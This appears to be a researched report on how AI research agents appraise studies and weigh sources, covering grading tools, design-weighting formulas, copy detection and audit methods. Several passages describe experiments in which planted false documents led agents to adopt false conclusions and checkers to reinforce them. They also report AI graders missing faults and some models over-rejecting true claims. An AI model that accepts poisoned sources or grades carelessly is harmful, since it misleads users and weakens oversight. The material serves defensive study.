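*Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a program that breaks appraisal into narrow questions of this kind. It collects a paper, its registration and its protocol (the detailed plan for a trial). Language models then extract facts, such as the planned number of participants, and must link each one to a passage or mark it as unavailable.

Kurate scores a paper on eight dimensions: statistical power (whether the study was large enough to detect the effect it looked for), causal identification, preregistration, selective reporting, measurement validity, advance planning of the analysis, transparency, and funding and conflicts of interest. It combines the scores into a grade from A to F. Separate "dealbreaker" checks, such as whether the randomisation was sound, can exclude a paper regardless of its grade.

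SPRINT, a large trial of blood pressure targets, gets an A. The researchers planned for 9,250 participants and randomised 9,361. They submitted the registration 11 days before the trial began, and the main outcome in the paper matches the one they registered. The trial loses marks because the paper doesn't fully explain how staff concealed the allocation, and because it refers readers elsewhere for the researchers' financial interests.

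In October 2026, Vowels and Cummins reported results for 4,347 papers, most of them on randomised trials. About 28% were graded A or B. Kurate excluded 2,287 papers (53%) from use as evidence, including 72 of the 280 graded A, since a paper can have a high average despite one fatal flaw. It passed 225 without a caveat.

Vowels and Cummins validated the program by comparing the facts it extracted with experts' labels for 60 documents not used in development. It matched 221 of 242 labels in trial protocols (91%) and 294 of 370 in published results (79%). This shows that Kurate can usually find what a paper reports. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet compared its scores, grades or exclusions with experts' judgements. The 53% could therefore be an accurate picture of medical research or another case of too much suspicion.

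Some of Kurate's grades may be unfair. The program found problems with statistical power in 64% of papers, but in the validation it correctly extracted the reason for the sample size from only 17 of 30 published results, so it may have missed reasons that some papers gave. Only 4% of papers from before 2000 got a C or better, compared with 71% of those from 2020 onwards, partly because older trials seldom have a public registration to check. An agent that uses such grades should keep "Kurate found a problem" separate from "Kurate could not find the information".

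### A rule that weights evidence by design

A simpler approach is to multiply a study's score by a number that depends on its design. Bâra and Oprea (2026), in *Too much evidence, too little time*, do this in SCEPTER, a system that turns a description of a patient into recommendations based on medical papers. A language model reads each abstract and gives each claim a score V between 0 and 1 for the quality of the method behind it. SCEPTER then adjusts the score:

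V ← min(V × w, 1)

The arrow means that the result replaces the old V, and w is the weight for the design:

| Study design | w |
|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 1.00 |
| Systematic review | 0.95 |
| Randomised trial | 0.90 |
| Cohort study | 0.70 |
| Case-control study | 0.60 |
| Survey at one point in time | 0.55 |
| Case series | 0.40 |
| Report on one patient | 0.35 |
| Expert opinion | 0.25 |
| Design not identified | 0.60 |

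Take two invented papers. A meta-analysis of zinc for broken bones in general has a dull abstract, and the model gives it a V of 0.60. A surgeon's opinion article about zinc for broken wrists is fluent and confident, and the model gives it 0.95. After weighting, the meta-analysis keeps 0.60 × 1.00 = 0.60, while the opinion falls to 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.24. The rule has reversed their order, and no opinion article can ever score above 0.25. (The cap at 1 never takes effect, because neither V nor w can exceed 1.)

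The opinion article can still win at the next step. SCEPTER ranks claims by a total that also includes R, the claim's relevance to the patient, and E, the amount of literature on the hypothesis:

total = 0.4 × R + 0.2 × E + 0.4 × V

Suppose E is 0.80 for both papers. The opinion article is about wrists, so its R is 0.95, while the broader meta-analysis gets 0.50. The totals are:

Meta-analysis: 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.60

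Opinion: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.64

The opinion's relevance has made up for its weak evidence. SCEPTER's final selection might not remove the opinion either, because it keeps any claim that no other claim beats on all three scores. A builder who wants to exclude weak evidence, however relevant, has to set a minimum for V instead of adding V to relevance.

The rule also depends on the model identifying the design correctly. If the model couldn't classify the surgeon's article, w would be 0.60 and V would be 0.57, close to the meta-analysis's V. An agent would be safer giving an unidentified design a low weight until the agent has read the methods.

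Bâra and Oprea tested SCEPTER on 150 cases from a university counselling service. Five psychologists rated its usefulness at 4.9 out of 5, compared with 2.1 for a basic version. But the versions differed in several ways, so the ratings don't show whether the weights helped. A high usefulness rating also doesn't show that a recommendation is correct.

Zhao, Gu and Fang (2026), in *Brain AI Scientist*, use a broader formula for psychiatric brain scans. It gives most weight to the level of evidence and the quality of the study, but also includes the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. Including the impact factor rewards a weak study for appearing in a famous journal. Their comparison with GPT-3.5, a much older model, covered 17 cases, so it provides little evidence about the formula.

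### Where ranking by design fails

A meta-analysis can be no better than the studies in it. Guyatt and colleagues describe one that combined four trials of the antibiotic azithromycin for gum disease. Overall, the drug reduced bleeding, but three trials with a high risk of bias carried 85% of the weight, and the only trial with a low risk had 28 patients and found no clear effect. The reviewers lowered their rating, as GRADE requires. Under SCEPTER's rule, the result would keep its full weight because it came from a meta-analysis. With a V of 0.90, it would stay at 0.90, while an excellent large trial with the same V would drop to 0.81. The model could set a lower V if it detected the problem, but it receives only the abstract.

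Ranking by design also undervalues some studies without a control group. *Core GRADE 4* describes a study that followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and found that 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel within 30 days. Since this almost never happens to people who haven't had the procedure, a control group would add almost nothing. Guyatt and colleagues consider such a study high-certainty evidence of harm. If SCEPTER's model classed this study as a case series, its weight would be 0.40.

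Some questions can't be answered with randomised trials. For example, researchers can't ethically assign babies to sleep on their fronts to see whether more of them die. A review of observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. A reviewer using GRADE would start this evidence at low certainty and raise it one level for the size of the effect. An agent that waited for a randomised trial would withhold advice that could save lives.

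Some treatments have hardly any formal evidence because their benefit is so obvious that nobody has thought a study worthwhile. Guyatt and colleagues give adrenaline for anaphylactic shock as an example. An agent that counts trials may describe adrenaline as poorly supported. It should instead explain why the trials don't exist and report what happened to patients before the treatment was available.

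The hierarchy also applies mainly to questions about what a treatment does. To find out how many people break a wrist each year, an agent needs a good survey or hospital records, and a randomised trial would be useless. The agent therefore has to work out what kind of question the user is asking before deciding which study design to give the most weight.

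## Which rules for weighing sources work

An agent that has appraised each study still has to decide what to believe when its sources disagree, or agree because they copied each other. Developers usually give it a general rule, such as preferring authoritative publishers or requiring a second source. Researchers have tested several of these rules against false documents. Some cut errors sharply, but none eliminated them, and one model did worse with two defences together than with either alone.

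### Prefer authoritative publishers

This rule depends on a publisher's name being a fair guide to whether its claims are true. It takes little work to apply, because the agent can use it on a list of search results before opening any of them, and Anthropic's prompts include a version of it. But an agent that relies on names will also trust invented publishers, as the fictitious institutes in the MisKnow-Agent experiment showed. A strict version would also discard the specialist's blog that first reported a software fault. Nobody seems to have measured how the rule affects a research agent's reports.

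Weighing sources by their track records works better than weighing them by name, if the model uses the records. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models two sources that disagreed, along with how often each had been right before. They then swapped the records and measured how many more choices went to the source that now had the better record. GPT-6 Sol always chose the source with the better record, an effect of 100 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records didn't change its choices.

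Telling models how to weigh evidence helped some of them. When Zhang and colleagues added a principle for weighing evidence to a structured list of the records, the effect of track record rose by 39.2 points in one Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and by 47.2 points in another. A smaller Qwen model showed no comparable gain.

A model that follows one rule may ignore another. GPT-6 Sol responded more to a source's track record than to independence, and its choices moved by only 0.7 points when the researchers varied whether reports rested on independent evidence. GPT-5.4 did the opposite, moving by 70.2 points for independence and 6.3 for track record. Builders therefore have to state and test each rule separately. Track record is also harder to use on the open web, because few publishers have a record of how often they were right.

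### Prefer primary sources

Here the assumption is that the original record exists, that the agent can open it and that it is honest. *DRNoise* offers the best measurement, because each of its tasks sets a false summary against true records. GPT-5.4 had solved 81 of the 100 tasks without the summary. With the summary present, the researchers added one of three instructions to the prompt:

| Added instruction | Correct answers (of 100) | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
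|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| Verify the answer against the retrieved documents and keep searching | 28 | 69.1% |
| Check any summary against the underlying records, and trust the records if they conflict | 67 | 19.8% |
| Cite at least two independent records before answering | 64 | 21.0% |

The general instruction probably did little because it left the model to decide what counts as verification, and a false summary that states the answer in a sense supports it. The other two instructions specify which kind of document to believe. Asking for two records worked no better than asking the model to trust records over summaries.

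The researchers wrote these two instructions knowing that the false document was a summary and that the records were true, which a builder won't know in advance. *DRNoise* presents the instructions as probes of what the model can do rather than as fair tests of a defence. No task included a correct summary and a faulty record, so trusting the records could never mislead the model.

Preferring primary sources can still lead an agent to unreliable evidence on the web. A retracted zinc trial is a primary source, and so is a software company's survey of its own customers. The rule also requires extra searches, and it fails when the original is behind a paywall.

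A rule to prefer primary sources also needs a careful definition of "primary". A good systematic review is a secondary source, but it is often a better guide than any single trial it includes. The agent should use the rule to trace where a claim came from, and then appraise what it finds there.

### Why five copies count as one witness

The next rule requires at least two independent sources for any important claim. It works only if the sources reached their conclusions separately, and a small calculation shows how much their independence matters.

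Suppose that a company announces in a press release that its booking software cuts missed appointments by 40%, and that five news sites publish the claim. The agent starts with even odds that the claim is true. Assume that a source that investigates for itself will support a true claim 65% of the time and a false one 35% of the time. Each such source multiplies the odds by:

0.65 ÷ 0.35 = 1.86

If five sites had investigated separately, the odds would be 1.86⁵, or about 22 to 1, which is a probability of 96%.

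But suppose that all five copied the press release. Once the release exists, they publish the claim whether it is true or false, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 1 = 1. The only evidence is then the company's own statement. If the company is as reliable as the sources above, the probability is 65%, however many sources copy the release. A company with something to sell is probably less reliable. If it would issue the release 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the odds rise only to 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 and the probability to 53%.

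Many real cases lie between copying and independence. For example, a reporter might start from the press release and then phone two of the company's customers. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide when each report is right 65% of the time. The correlation in the table measures how far the reports tend to be right or wrong together, and the last column again assumes even starting odds.

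| Correlation | Worth in independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate errors) | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 65% |

An instruction to count each source once is therefore correct when reports from the same source are copies, but otherwise gives them too little weight. Shao and colleagues tested such an instruction on four models that had been told how reliable and how dependent the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without it. When three reports shared a source label but had separate errors, both models followed the instruction, discarded good evidence and typically missed the right answer by about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give agreeing reports too much weight, so the instruction improved its answers for exact copies but worsened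 them for reports with separate errors.

The strongest models can evidently do this arithmetic. A research agent's difficulty comes earlier, because no web page states its correlation with the others.

### Finding out which pages share an origin

Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample held only about 28% of the collection, so many near-copies were missing from it. In a labelled sample of 150 matches, 52 were stories from a news agency, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were licensed content and 8 reproduced a press release. The other matches included 27 false ones, caused by text such as login pages.

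The team then showed four models false claims about invented people, as reports from invented outlets. These are the shares of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
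| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models counted copies as confirmation despite the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected. With the note, it accepted fewer claims than it had from a single unlabelled report, and it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. It apparently treated the note as a warning about the claim, when the note only meant that three reports should count as one. All four models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may handle such notes better.

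Removing copies before the model sees them works more reliably than describing them. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed each model only the earliest report from each group of detected copies. The share of copied lies the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points. The gain was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already believed claims backed by a single report.

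Ordinary text matching finds lightly edited reprints (92% of them in the team's test) but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. For those, the team measured how many names, dates, figures and quotations in a later report were missing from an earlier one:

novelty = items that appear only in the later report ÷ all items in the later report

A report with a novelty below 0.4 counts as a copy. This rule caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists add names and figures of their own.

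On 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, using both detectors cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for copies and 14% for rewrites. Rewrites with invented details were still accepted 34% of the time. The detectors also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

Simply counting reports, without the model, worked poorly in the simulation. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports let in every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate groups of reports still let in 57% of the copied lies, because the detector misses 8% of copies and each missed copy looks like a new source. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. This second rule also rejected the half of the true claims that had only one source, and it accepted every lie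 that two sources had agreed on without copying each other.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that a rule that uses only the reports cannot in general tell copies from independent confirmation, because identical reports can arise either way. The paper also tests a method that groups reports by similarity. Rewording the reports changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while quadrupling the number of real sources changed it by only 0.04.

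The agent has to record where each claim came from while it still has the page open. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for forecasting agents, the agents keep a list of established facts and can attach a note to each one, such as "three articles, but all cite the same press release". Their reasoning isn't carried forward from step to step, so any judgement they leave out of the notes is lost.

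### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues found that a repeated claim could outweigh a government source, and they tried two remedies. The first was a prompt that asked the model to assess the sources' credibility and not to let repetition influence its choice. This weakened the effect, but in most cases the models still ranked the sources differently than they had without repetition.

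The second was to retrain a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer as if the repetition weren't there. The original model served as the teacher. The copy in training was penalised for two kinds of departure from the teacher's answers:

penalty = 0.2 × difference without repetition + 0.8 × difference with repetition

The teacher sees each claim once in both terms. In the second term, the student sees one of the claims twice but still has to give the teacher's answer.

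Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. That figure comes from tests that set a claim without a source against one from a government agency. Repeating the unsourced claim shifted the original model's answers by 45.9 points and the retrained model's by 9.55. The retrained model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the agency. The training had used only newspapers and named people as sources, so its effect extended to kinds of source it hadn't covered.

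These results come from one small model choosing between two short tables, without searching or reasoning. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have worked in a setting this simple. The method also does not establish which source the model should favour, so if the original model favoured the wrong one, the retrained model will too.

### Check claims during the research or afterwards

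Zhu and colleagues tested two broader defences on DeerFlow, one of the agents that had adopted planted conclusions. The first, a verification prompt, requires the agent to treat everything it retrieves as unverified. The agent may use a claim that affects its conclusion only if a primary or directly relevant source supports it, or if independent reliable sources do, and must qualify or omit claims without that support. The prompt does not indicate which documents are false.

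The second defence is a checking agent that works on the finished report. It picks out the important claims, searches for evidence on each, and keeps those it finds supported. It corrects claims that the evidence contradicts and qualifies or removes those it can't confirm. The checker runs on the same language model as the first agent and searches the same collection, including the false documents.

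| Defence | False-conclusion adoption rate, three models | Intern-S1-Pro alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–76% | 76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% | 57% |
| Checking agent | 20–58% | 58% |
| Both | 15–62% | 62% |

Each defence helped every model, but the results varied widely. Combining the two worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, but worked less well than either defence alone for Intern-S1-Pro.

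Zhu and colleagues suggest that the checker found the false documents again and accepted them as true, which undid part of what the prompt had achieved. The checker's instructions allow this. For example, the first agent, made cautious by the prompt, might write that no standard setting solves the catalyst problem. The checker could then search, find the paper about "isotropic_field", which contradicts the report, and "correct" the sentence. A checker that could only delete or soften claims could not introduce this kind of error.

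The difference between 62% and 57% is five reports in 100, which could be chance. But if the two defences had worked independently, the rate should have been about 43.5% (57% × 58 ÷ 76). That gap is too large to dismiss and suggests that much the same documents misled both the checker and the first agent.

A related weakness of the verification prompt is that an agent can follow it and still accept a false claim. The false documents looked like papers from research institutes, so they could pass for the primary source that the prompt requires. The agent could also find up to three of them, each from a different invented institute, which would look like independent support.

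Both defences need extra searches, and they may also remove true claims that are hard to confirm. The adoption rate counts only false conclusions, so it doesn't measure how many true claims the defences remove. This loss is worth measuring because Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected true claims after a note about their source.

Adding more agents to check sources won't necessarily help. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read the same feed of material and then pooled their views. They accepted rumours more than half the time, whether they took a majority vote or had their conclusions reviewed by a judge with access to the original material. Agents that read the same pages don't provide independent confirmation, just as five news sites repeating one press release don't.

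A builder can make the checker more independent of the first agent by giving it a different search engine, a different language model, and direct access to registries and official databases. Withholding the first agent's sources until the checker has done its own search would also help. These are reasonable inferences from the failures above, but none of the experiments tested them.

### When every source is sound

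All the rules so far concern whether to believe a particular source or claim. An agent can follow all of them and still mislead its reader by what it chooses to read.

Suppose ten good trials have tested zinc for broken wrists, and four found a benefit while six found none. The agent first searches for "zinc speeds fracture healing" and opens a trial that found a benefit. It borrows that trial's wording for its next query, which brings up similar trials. After reading four trials, it stops searching and reports that three of them found a benefit. Every trial is sound and every citation is accurate, but the reader will think 75% of trials favour zinc when only 40% do.

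In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the order of search results affects what models read. They took 200 questions from a collection of medical reviews, covering 3,169 studies, and scored each study from −1 to 1 by the direction of its result. Two models searched the studies for each question in four rounds. When the researchers listed supporting studies first instead of opposing ones, the average score of the studies the models read changed by 0.24, although the available evidence was the same.

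The effect was larger in a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 questions from another collection, where the order changed the average by 0.58 after two documents. The paired runs began with the same query, but by the fourth search 64% of the pairs had different queries.

To correct for this, Xiao's team developed a method called CESS (Causal Evidence Selection Correction). It first predicts a score for every document in the collection, including those the agent never opens. It then uses the opened documents to correct the average. For a single search, the formula is:

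estimate = average prediction + (actual score − predicted score) ÷ (N × p)

N is the number of documents and p is the probability that the agent would pick the document it opened. In a collection of 20, an error on a document with a 50% chance of selection gets a weight of 0.1, while an error on one with a 1% chance gets a weight of 5. A document the agent was unlikely to open represents many others it passed over. Over several searches, the method averages these corrections and allows for the chance that the agent would have stopped sooner. It then scales the total down, because a few heavily weighted documents can make the estimate erratic.

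On the medical questions, CESS reduced the distance from the average of the whole collection by 9.2% compared with a plain average of the opened documents, and it reduced the influence of the order by 39.4%. With the public agent, the reductions were 60.1% and 87.2%, respectively.

Most of the improvement in accuracy with the public agent came from the predictions. The predictions alone, without anything the agent had read, had an average error of 0.240, compared with 0.229 for CESS and 0.573 for the plain average. But on the medical questions, the predictions alone did worse than the plain average, so the documents the agent read contributed more.

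CESS suits auditors with a fixed collection because it needs a list of every candidate document and the probability of each choice, and nobody has either for the open web. It estimates what the collection supports, which may not be the truth. In the tests, weak and strong studies had equal weight, though the method allows other weights, and the collections lacked trials that companies never published.

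An agent on the open web can still take simpler precautions. It can search for the opposite conclusion in equally direct words, such as "zinc no effect fracture healing". It can also list all the relevant studies before opening any, so that it can write "four of the ten trials found" in its report. For medical questions, it can take this list from a recent systematic review. Xiao and colleagues didn't test these precautions, but each addresses a step where their agents went wrong.

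### Which rule to apply when

| Rule | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer authoritative publishers | Content farms and anonymous posts | Invented institutes; bad papers in good journals |
| Prefer primary sources | Summaries that are wrong or out of date | Originals that are retracted, fabricated or biased |
| Require independent corroboration | Several pages that repeat one source | Well-disguised copies; sources that coordinate |
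| Treat claims as unverified | Claims that no document supports | False documents that look like support |
| Have a second agent check | Errors that a fresh search can expose | Falsehoods that the checker also finds and believes |
| Search for opposing evidence | A one-sided choice of sound sources | Studies that nobody published |

The order matters because some rules depend on the results of others. An agent can't count independent sources, for example, until it knows where each claim came from. A workable sequence is:

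1. Search for evidence on both sides and list the candidates. Use the publisher's reputation only to decide what to open first.
2. For each claim that affects the conclusion, follow the links to the primary source and record it in the notes.
3. Run the lookups that ordinary code can do, beginning with retractions, and appraise the studies that remain.
4. Group the pages that share an origin and count each group of plain copies once. Give some extra credit to a page that added its own investigation.
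5. Weigh the groups against each other. If a claim has only one source, report it with that limitation, because many true claims have only one.
6. Give the draft to a checker that searches elsewhere. Let it flag, soften or delete claims, but require a traced and appraised source before it adds or reverses one.

The instruction to treat claims as unverified applies throughout, so a page found in the last search should go through steps 2 to 5 like any other.

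## How to test an agent's source judgment

A builder who writes these rules into an agent still has to check whether the agent follows them, and a buyer usually can't see the rules. Both can audit the agent by giving it questions for which unreliable sources are easy to find and counting how often its reports rely on those sources.

### What a citation check measures

Many evaluations check citations instead, because software can do that for any report. For *Cited but Not Verified*, researchers gave 14 models research questions from a set of 130. Software then paired each link with the sentences it covered and tested whether the link opened, and a language model scored the page's relevance and its support for the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

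| Model | Link opened | Page relevant | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column may be too harsh. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, omitted it or left the grader uncertain. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a model could lose marks for sentences the link was not intended to support.

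None of the three scores depends on whether the page deserves trust, so a sentence that accurately reports the retracted zinc trial would get full marks. A careful agent might score lower than one that copies figures from abstracts, because a sentence that weighs three studies against each other is harder to match to one page.

An audit should still include a citation check, because longer searches can make citations less accurate. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Several of the rules for weighing sources require extra searches, so an agent that follows them could rely on fewer bad papers but misreport more good ones.

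### Choosing the questions

The auditor starts with sources that have a known problem. The auditor can search Retraction Watch's database for retracted papers in the fields the agent will cover and keep those whose notices describe unreliable data. The set should include obscure retractions, since some tools flag only the famous ones. It can also include a paper from a hijacked journal, a small study that better trials have contradicted, or a vendor's "best products" list. For each source, the auditor writes down in advance what is wrong with it and what a sound answer would contain, because a fluent report may otherwise influence the marking.

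The questions should sound like a user's, for example "Does zinc help broken wrists to heal?" Yao and colleagues used the form "Which study concludes that...?", which is a good way to test whether an agent warns about a paper it has found, but makes the paper come up more often than it would in ordinary use. The auditor should also run a few searches by hand to confirm that the weak source is easy to find.

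Each question needs a matching question about a sound paper of similar design, from the same journal and about the same year. Without the matching questions, an agent that distrusts every paper would get a perfect score. They also show how often the agent finds papers of this kind at all. The auditor should run both sets of questions in the same week, so that the products don't change in between, as they did for Labenbacher and colleagues. The auditor also has to check whether the supposedly sound papers have been retracted. Thelwall found three retracted articles in a comparison set of about 34,000, all with "RETRACTED:" in the title.

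Some partner items should be harder, with citations that look outdated but are acceptable. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) designed such items to test whether AI models notice that an answer cites an outdated internet standard. One item cites the old standard for a date before its replacement existed, so the citation is correct. Another cites an old standard that a newer one amended but did not replace. A model that objects to anything old will fail both.

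A test could include an unretracted paper by an author with many retractions, or the corrected version of a paper that its journal retracted and republished. An agent that judges by the author's name or by the word "retracted" in search results will wrongly reject these papers.

### Running the questions and scoring the reports

The auditor should run each question about five times, each in a new session, because the same agent can give different answers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents on the same benchmark ten times and found that their success rates varied substantially between runs. The variation persisted at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Search engines add more variation. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper describing a research agent, reports that the same query can return noticeably different results when repeated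 almost immediately, and that the results differ more a week later.

If an agent relies on a certain retracted paper in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the fault, but five runs have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of all missing it.

For every run, the auditor saves the report, the date, the product's version and, if the product provides it, the list of pages the agent opened. The auditor then marks how the report treats the chosen paper:

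| What the report does | If the paper is retracted | If the paper is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cites it as support, without a warning | Miss | Correct |
| Warns that it is retracted | Correct | False alarm |
| Warns about it for another reason | Miss, noted separately | Check whether the reason is valid |
| Leaves it out after opening it | Probably correct | Check why |
| Leaves it out and never opened it | Not tested | Not tested |

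The last row stops an agent from getting credit for avoiding a retracted paper it never found. If the product doesn't show which pages the agent opened, the auditor can only compare how often the retracted and sound papers appear.

The reason for a warning matters because models often object to something other than an outdated citation. When Claude Opus 4.5 checked 48 answers that cited the current standard, it objected to 19 of them but never said the standard was out of date. Shah and colleagues therefore counted an outdated citation as caught only if the model gave the right reason.

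Misses and false alarms need separate totals. In an audit with equal numbers of retracted and sound papers, an agent that warns about every paper and an agent that never warns would both be 50% accurate, despite having opposite faults. As with the false-conclusion adoption rate, it also helps to count how often the agent opened the weak source and how often it then relied on it.

### The retraction-aware score

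Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a score for reliance on retracted work:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ citations that support a claim)

If no citation supports a claim, the divisor is set to 1 to avoid dividing by zero. A report loses no marks for mentioning a retracted paper as history or explaining its retraction.

Suppose an agent that never checks for retractions answers two questions. For a broad one about how bones heal, it cites 40 papers as support, two of them retracted:

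1 − 2/40 = 0.95

For a narrow one about zinc and broken wrists, it cites ten papers, four of them retracted:

1 − 4/10 = 0.60

The agent was equally careless both times, but there was more retracted work to find on the narrow question. If an audit contained 19 questions like the broad one and one like the narrow one, the agent's average would be 0.93, which looks good. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature may often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare. He therefore recommends looking at its score on contested or fraud-prone questions.

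The score has other weaknesses. An agent can raise it by adding sound citations. With 30 more of them, the answer about zinc would score 0.90 instead of 0.60 while still relying on the same four retracted papers. A report with no citations scores a perfect 1. The score also leaves out false alarms and gives the same weight to a retracted trial that decides the answer as to one that supports a passing remark. An auditor should report the score separately for each type of question, together with the number of misses and supporting citations.

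### How much a small audit can show

In MIT Technology Review's tests, Consensus cited 18 of 21 retracted papers in June 2025 and five of 21 in August. To estimate how it would do on similar papers, an auditor needs a confidence interval. The usual formula for a percentage gives 71% to 101% for the June result, which is impossible. If an agent never fails, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is:

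(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. SciPy, a free software library, can calculate the interval.

| Result | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 21 | 86% | 65–95% |
| 5 of 21 | 24% | 11–45% |
| 6 of 30 | 20% | 10–37% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–16% |

The two intervals for Consensus don't overlap, so 21 papers were enough to detect a change that large, but they are too few to rank similar products. A rival that cited eight of the papers in August might be no worse than Consensus. An auditor needs almost 100 questions to estimate a rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points either way.

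A clean result also leaves room for failures. If an agent's true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in 60 independent runs is (1 − f)⁶⁰. That chance is 5% when f is 4.9%, so 60 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%. (The Wilson interval's upper limit is slightly higher, at 6%, because it allows for error in both directions.)

The 60 runs have to be independent, but repeated runs of the same question aren't. If the auditor asks 12 questions five times each, and each question gives the same result every time, the auditor has only 12 independent observations and the upper limit is 22%.

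In Gracia's study, five models answered questions about corrected passages of EU law, and 57 of the 127 answers that committed to one version (45%) gave the wrong one. Treating every answer as independent gave an interval of 36–54% for this error rate, but allowing for several answers to the same question widened it to 31–60%.

A simple solution is to count each question once, marking it as a failure if the agent relied on the weak source in any run, and to calculate the Wilson interval from the number of questions. The auditor has to use the same number of runs for every agent, because an agent with more runs has more chances to fail each question.

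### When an AI grader can score sources

An audit with 30 questions, 30 partners and five runs of each produces 300 reports. People would need weeks to read every source behind them, so developers often use an AI grader, a language model that scores reports against written criteria.

Ordinary code should check for retractions, because a grader adds little to a complete list and can be misled by an incomplete one. Shah and colleagues gave four graders a correct list of replaced standards, and each caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations, about as many as a simple lookup would. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the list, so that it showed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The graders could also read the title, date and abstract of the old standard and its replacement. This is how many of the 24 they caught:

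| Grader | Texts only | Texts and incomplete list | Same list with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" made little difference. The explicit warning helped most of the graders but also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged eight of 48 older standards that were still valid, up from none. Retraction databases have gaps too, so an auditor who gives a grader a lookup result should add that the database is incomplete.

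Gemini passed all 23 of the answers it missed without noting any problems, so a person who reviewed only the reports a grader had flagged would never have seen them.

Graders also miss faults in research reports. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) introduced a fault, such as leaving out evidence, into one passage in each of 200 reports. Fourteen graders scored both versions, and the best, GPT-5.3-codex, scored the original higher in only 47.5% of pairs. Ties counted as failures, so this isn't worse than guessing. One bad passage also may not justify a lower mark for a whole report.

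Graders with a list of criteria did better when they scored passages instead of whole reports. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38% to 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 33% to 57%. Anthropic, by contrast, found that a single prompt covering all its criteria agreed best with people, but it published no figures. Jin and colleagues found that their grader became much less accurate when it received summaries or fragments of the source web pages. It is probably safest to grade one claim at a time but give the grader the whole source.

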